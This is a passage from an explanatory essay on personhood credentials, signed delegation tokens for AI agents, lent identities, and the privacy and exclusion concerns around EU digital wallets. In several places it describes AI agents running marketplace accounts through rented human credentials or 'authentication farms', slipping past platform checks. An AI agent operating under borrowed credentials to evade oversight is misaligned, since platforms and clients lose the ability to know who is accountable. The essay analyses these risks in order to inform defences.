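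*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a credential that shows a website only that its holder is human. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography. Enrolment would therefore depend on an in-person step, such as a visit to an office or having made one earlier to get a passport. The issuer could be a government, but doesn't have to be.

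The design's two basic requirements are that an issuer gives each person at most one credential and that nobody can link what the person does on different sites, even if the issuer and the sites cooperate.

Protecting users' privacy seems to conflict with the site's need to recognise someone who comes back for a second account. One way to do both is for the wallet to combine a secret number with the site's name. The result is always the same on Upwork, so Upwork can detect a second registration, but it is different on Fiverr. The wallet then proves that it calculated the result correctly from a valid credential, without revealing the secret number.

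Adler and colleagues prefer to have several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out of the internet. If a platform accepts *k* issuers and allows *m* accounts per credential, one person can open at most *k* × *m* accounts, and anyone who wants *N* accounts needs at least

*N* / (*k* × *m*)

people. With three issuers and one account per credential, an account for each of Didenko's 871 identities would require at least 291 people to enrol, and a list of stolen names and tax numbers wouldn't be enough.

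This limits scale, but an agent that sells one website a week needs only one account. Adler and colleagues make a similar point about dating sites, where a swindler could still hand one verified profile to an AI system but would do less damage than with hundreds.

A personhood credential also wouldn't be enough for a freelancer to get paid on Upwork. It deliberately leaves out the legal name, which the tax form, the sanctions screen and the bank all require. It might suit a site that wants to know that a person is behind each account and leaves payment to someone else. Adler and colleagues imagine a marketplace like this, where users' AI assistants post listings and negotiate deals, and other users can filter out assistants with no verified person behind them. If an assistant causes harm and its owner does nothing, the site suspends the owner's credential, but a client who wanted to sue would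 still not know the owner's name.

### Credentials for agents that act for someone

Delegation credentials are instead meant to let an honest owner show that an agent has permission to act. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want a website to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has allowed the action.

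They propose to build this on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The agent would carry three tokens, or signed digital statements:

- The user's token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent's token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, signed by the user, refers to the other two and says what the agent may do and until when.

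On Upwork, a delegation token might let an agent search for jobs and spend up to 40 Connects on proposals in one month, but not accept an offer or change the payout account. Upwork's existing connection for agents has similar limits, but Upwork has to rely on an outside AI tool to obtain the seller's confirmation. With a signed token, Upwork could check the seller's permission itself.

South and colleagues advise against relying on ordinary-language instructions to set an AI agent's permissions, because a model may misinterpret them or another party may manipulate it. They suggest having a model translate the owner's wishes into fixed rules, which the owner approves and the website enforces. They also warn that people stop reading approval requests when they get too many. But a seller who instead signs one broad permission may supervise the agent no better.

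South and colleagues describe a design rather than a working service. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes another extension of the same login standard. *AI Identity* (2026) found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable chain of delegation. It argues that today's login standards tend to leave two poor choices: the agent reuses its owner's token and looks like the owner, or it gets a key with very broad powers.

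Longer chains of delegation are even harder to check. If a seller's agent hires a second agent to draw the pictures for a website, and the second hires a third, no standard in general use lets the platform trace the third agent's authority back to the seller.

Some companies now call this kind of check "know your agent", by analogy with KYC. The products they have released so far are mostly for shopping, like the payment products for agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, lets an approved agent sign its requests so that an online shop can tell it from an ordinary bot.

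Delegation credentials would still be an improvement for supervised agents, because a platform that can recognise an authorised agent doesn't have to treat its speed or odd hours as signs of fraud. Agents without a credential would then attract more suspicion, and an agent working without a person's help has nobody to sign one.

### Lent and sold credentials

None of these credentials shows who benefits from the account. Someone who rents out her identity can enrol with her real details, unlock her wallet whenever the platform asks, and sign a delegation token for an agent that someone else runs. Every signature is valid, so the agent appears to the platform to be under her supervision.

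Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" if sites don't limit how often people can use a credential. People there would verify an account and hand it to an AI system, much as workers already solve captchas for bots for a fraction of a cent each. They suggest short expiry dates and regular re-authentication, which would force the AI system's operator to keep the person who verified the account available. They also concede that a site may have difficulty detecting when someone hands over an account after signing up.

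A one-per-person limit does give the lender something to lose. If there is a chance *p* that the site catches the arrangement and suspends the credential, and being able to use the site is worth *V* to the lender, a fee *f* is worth taking only if

*f* > *p* × *V*.

With a 20% chance of suspension, a freelancer who expects to earn $10,000 on Upwork (*V*) would take an expected loss of $2,000 in exchange for a $45 share of one payout. But *V* is close to zero for people who never meant to sell anything there, so an agent's operator would look for lenders among them. The privacy of personhood credentials makes this easier, because other sites can't link the lender to a suspension on Upwork.

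An EU wallet, by contrast, can carry the lender's legal name and produce legally binding signatures, so few people would hand a stranger the phone that holds it. But they might well be willing to keep the phone and approve an occasional login, and that may be all the agent needs.

A signed delegation could at least make it harder for a lender to later deny knowing about the agent, because it would give investigators a dated record that she had authorised it. With a shared password, there could be other explanations for the agent's access.

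### Privacy and exclusion

Critics worry that once proving an identity takes one tap, organisations will ask for it where they never did before. Mediafax's *Portofelul digital al UE ajunge pe telefoanele europenilor* reports this concern as "over-identification". Thomas Lohninger, who runs the digital rights group epicenter.works, says people should be free to share nothing or only part of a document. In Antena 3's *Actele tale, într-o singură aplicație*, he gives the example of a student who is asked for a student card and might share the university's name but not the student number.

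The law partly addresses this by requiring any company that accepts the wallet to declare in a public register what data it will request, and by forbidding it to ask users for more. The company must also accept a pseudonym when no law requires it to identify the user. Freelance sellers gain less from the pseudonym rule than most people, because tax law already requires platforms to identify them. But a platform could learn a seller's name for tax purposes without showing it to every client.

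Wallets could also make it possible to track people, and a record of every site where somebody proved their identity would reveal a lot about them. The law forbids issuers from tracking how people use their credentials without permission. It also requires wallets to support techniques that stop sites from linking a person's visits, unless identification is legally required. How well these protections work depends on technical standards that Lohninger considered only 50% to 60% complete in September.

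He also worries that a person's phone becomes a single point of failure. The owner of a stolen phone can have the wallet revoked. A larger breach would be more disruptive. If it makes a country's wallets unreliable, the country must suspend them without delay, and must withdraw them if it can't fix the problem within three months. Sellers with another way to identify themselves could keep working.

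The objection about exclusion is harder to answer. Adler and colleagues cite World Bank estimates that around 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Issuers can help some of them by offering more ways to enrol. Wultra (2026), which leads the Czech wallet project, promises more than 200 places where staff will help people register, and home visits for those who can't travel.

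That doesn't help a programmer in Lagos who sells to clients in Berlin. The EU's ban on disadvantaging people without a wallet may not protect her from subtler effects either. Adler and colleagues point out that when verification is voluntary, people start to treat a lack of it as a bad sign. In the earlier example, the share of fakes among applicants who sent a photo rose from 0.5% to about 1.2% only because honest people with wallets had left the group. Given that rise, a platform could reasonably respond with more video calls and longer reviews, but most of the people it delayed would be honest sellers whose governments don't offer a wallet.
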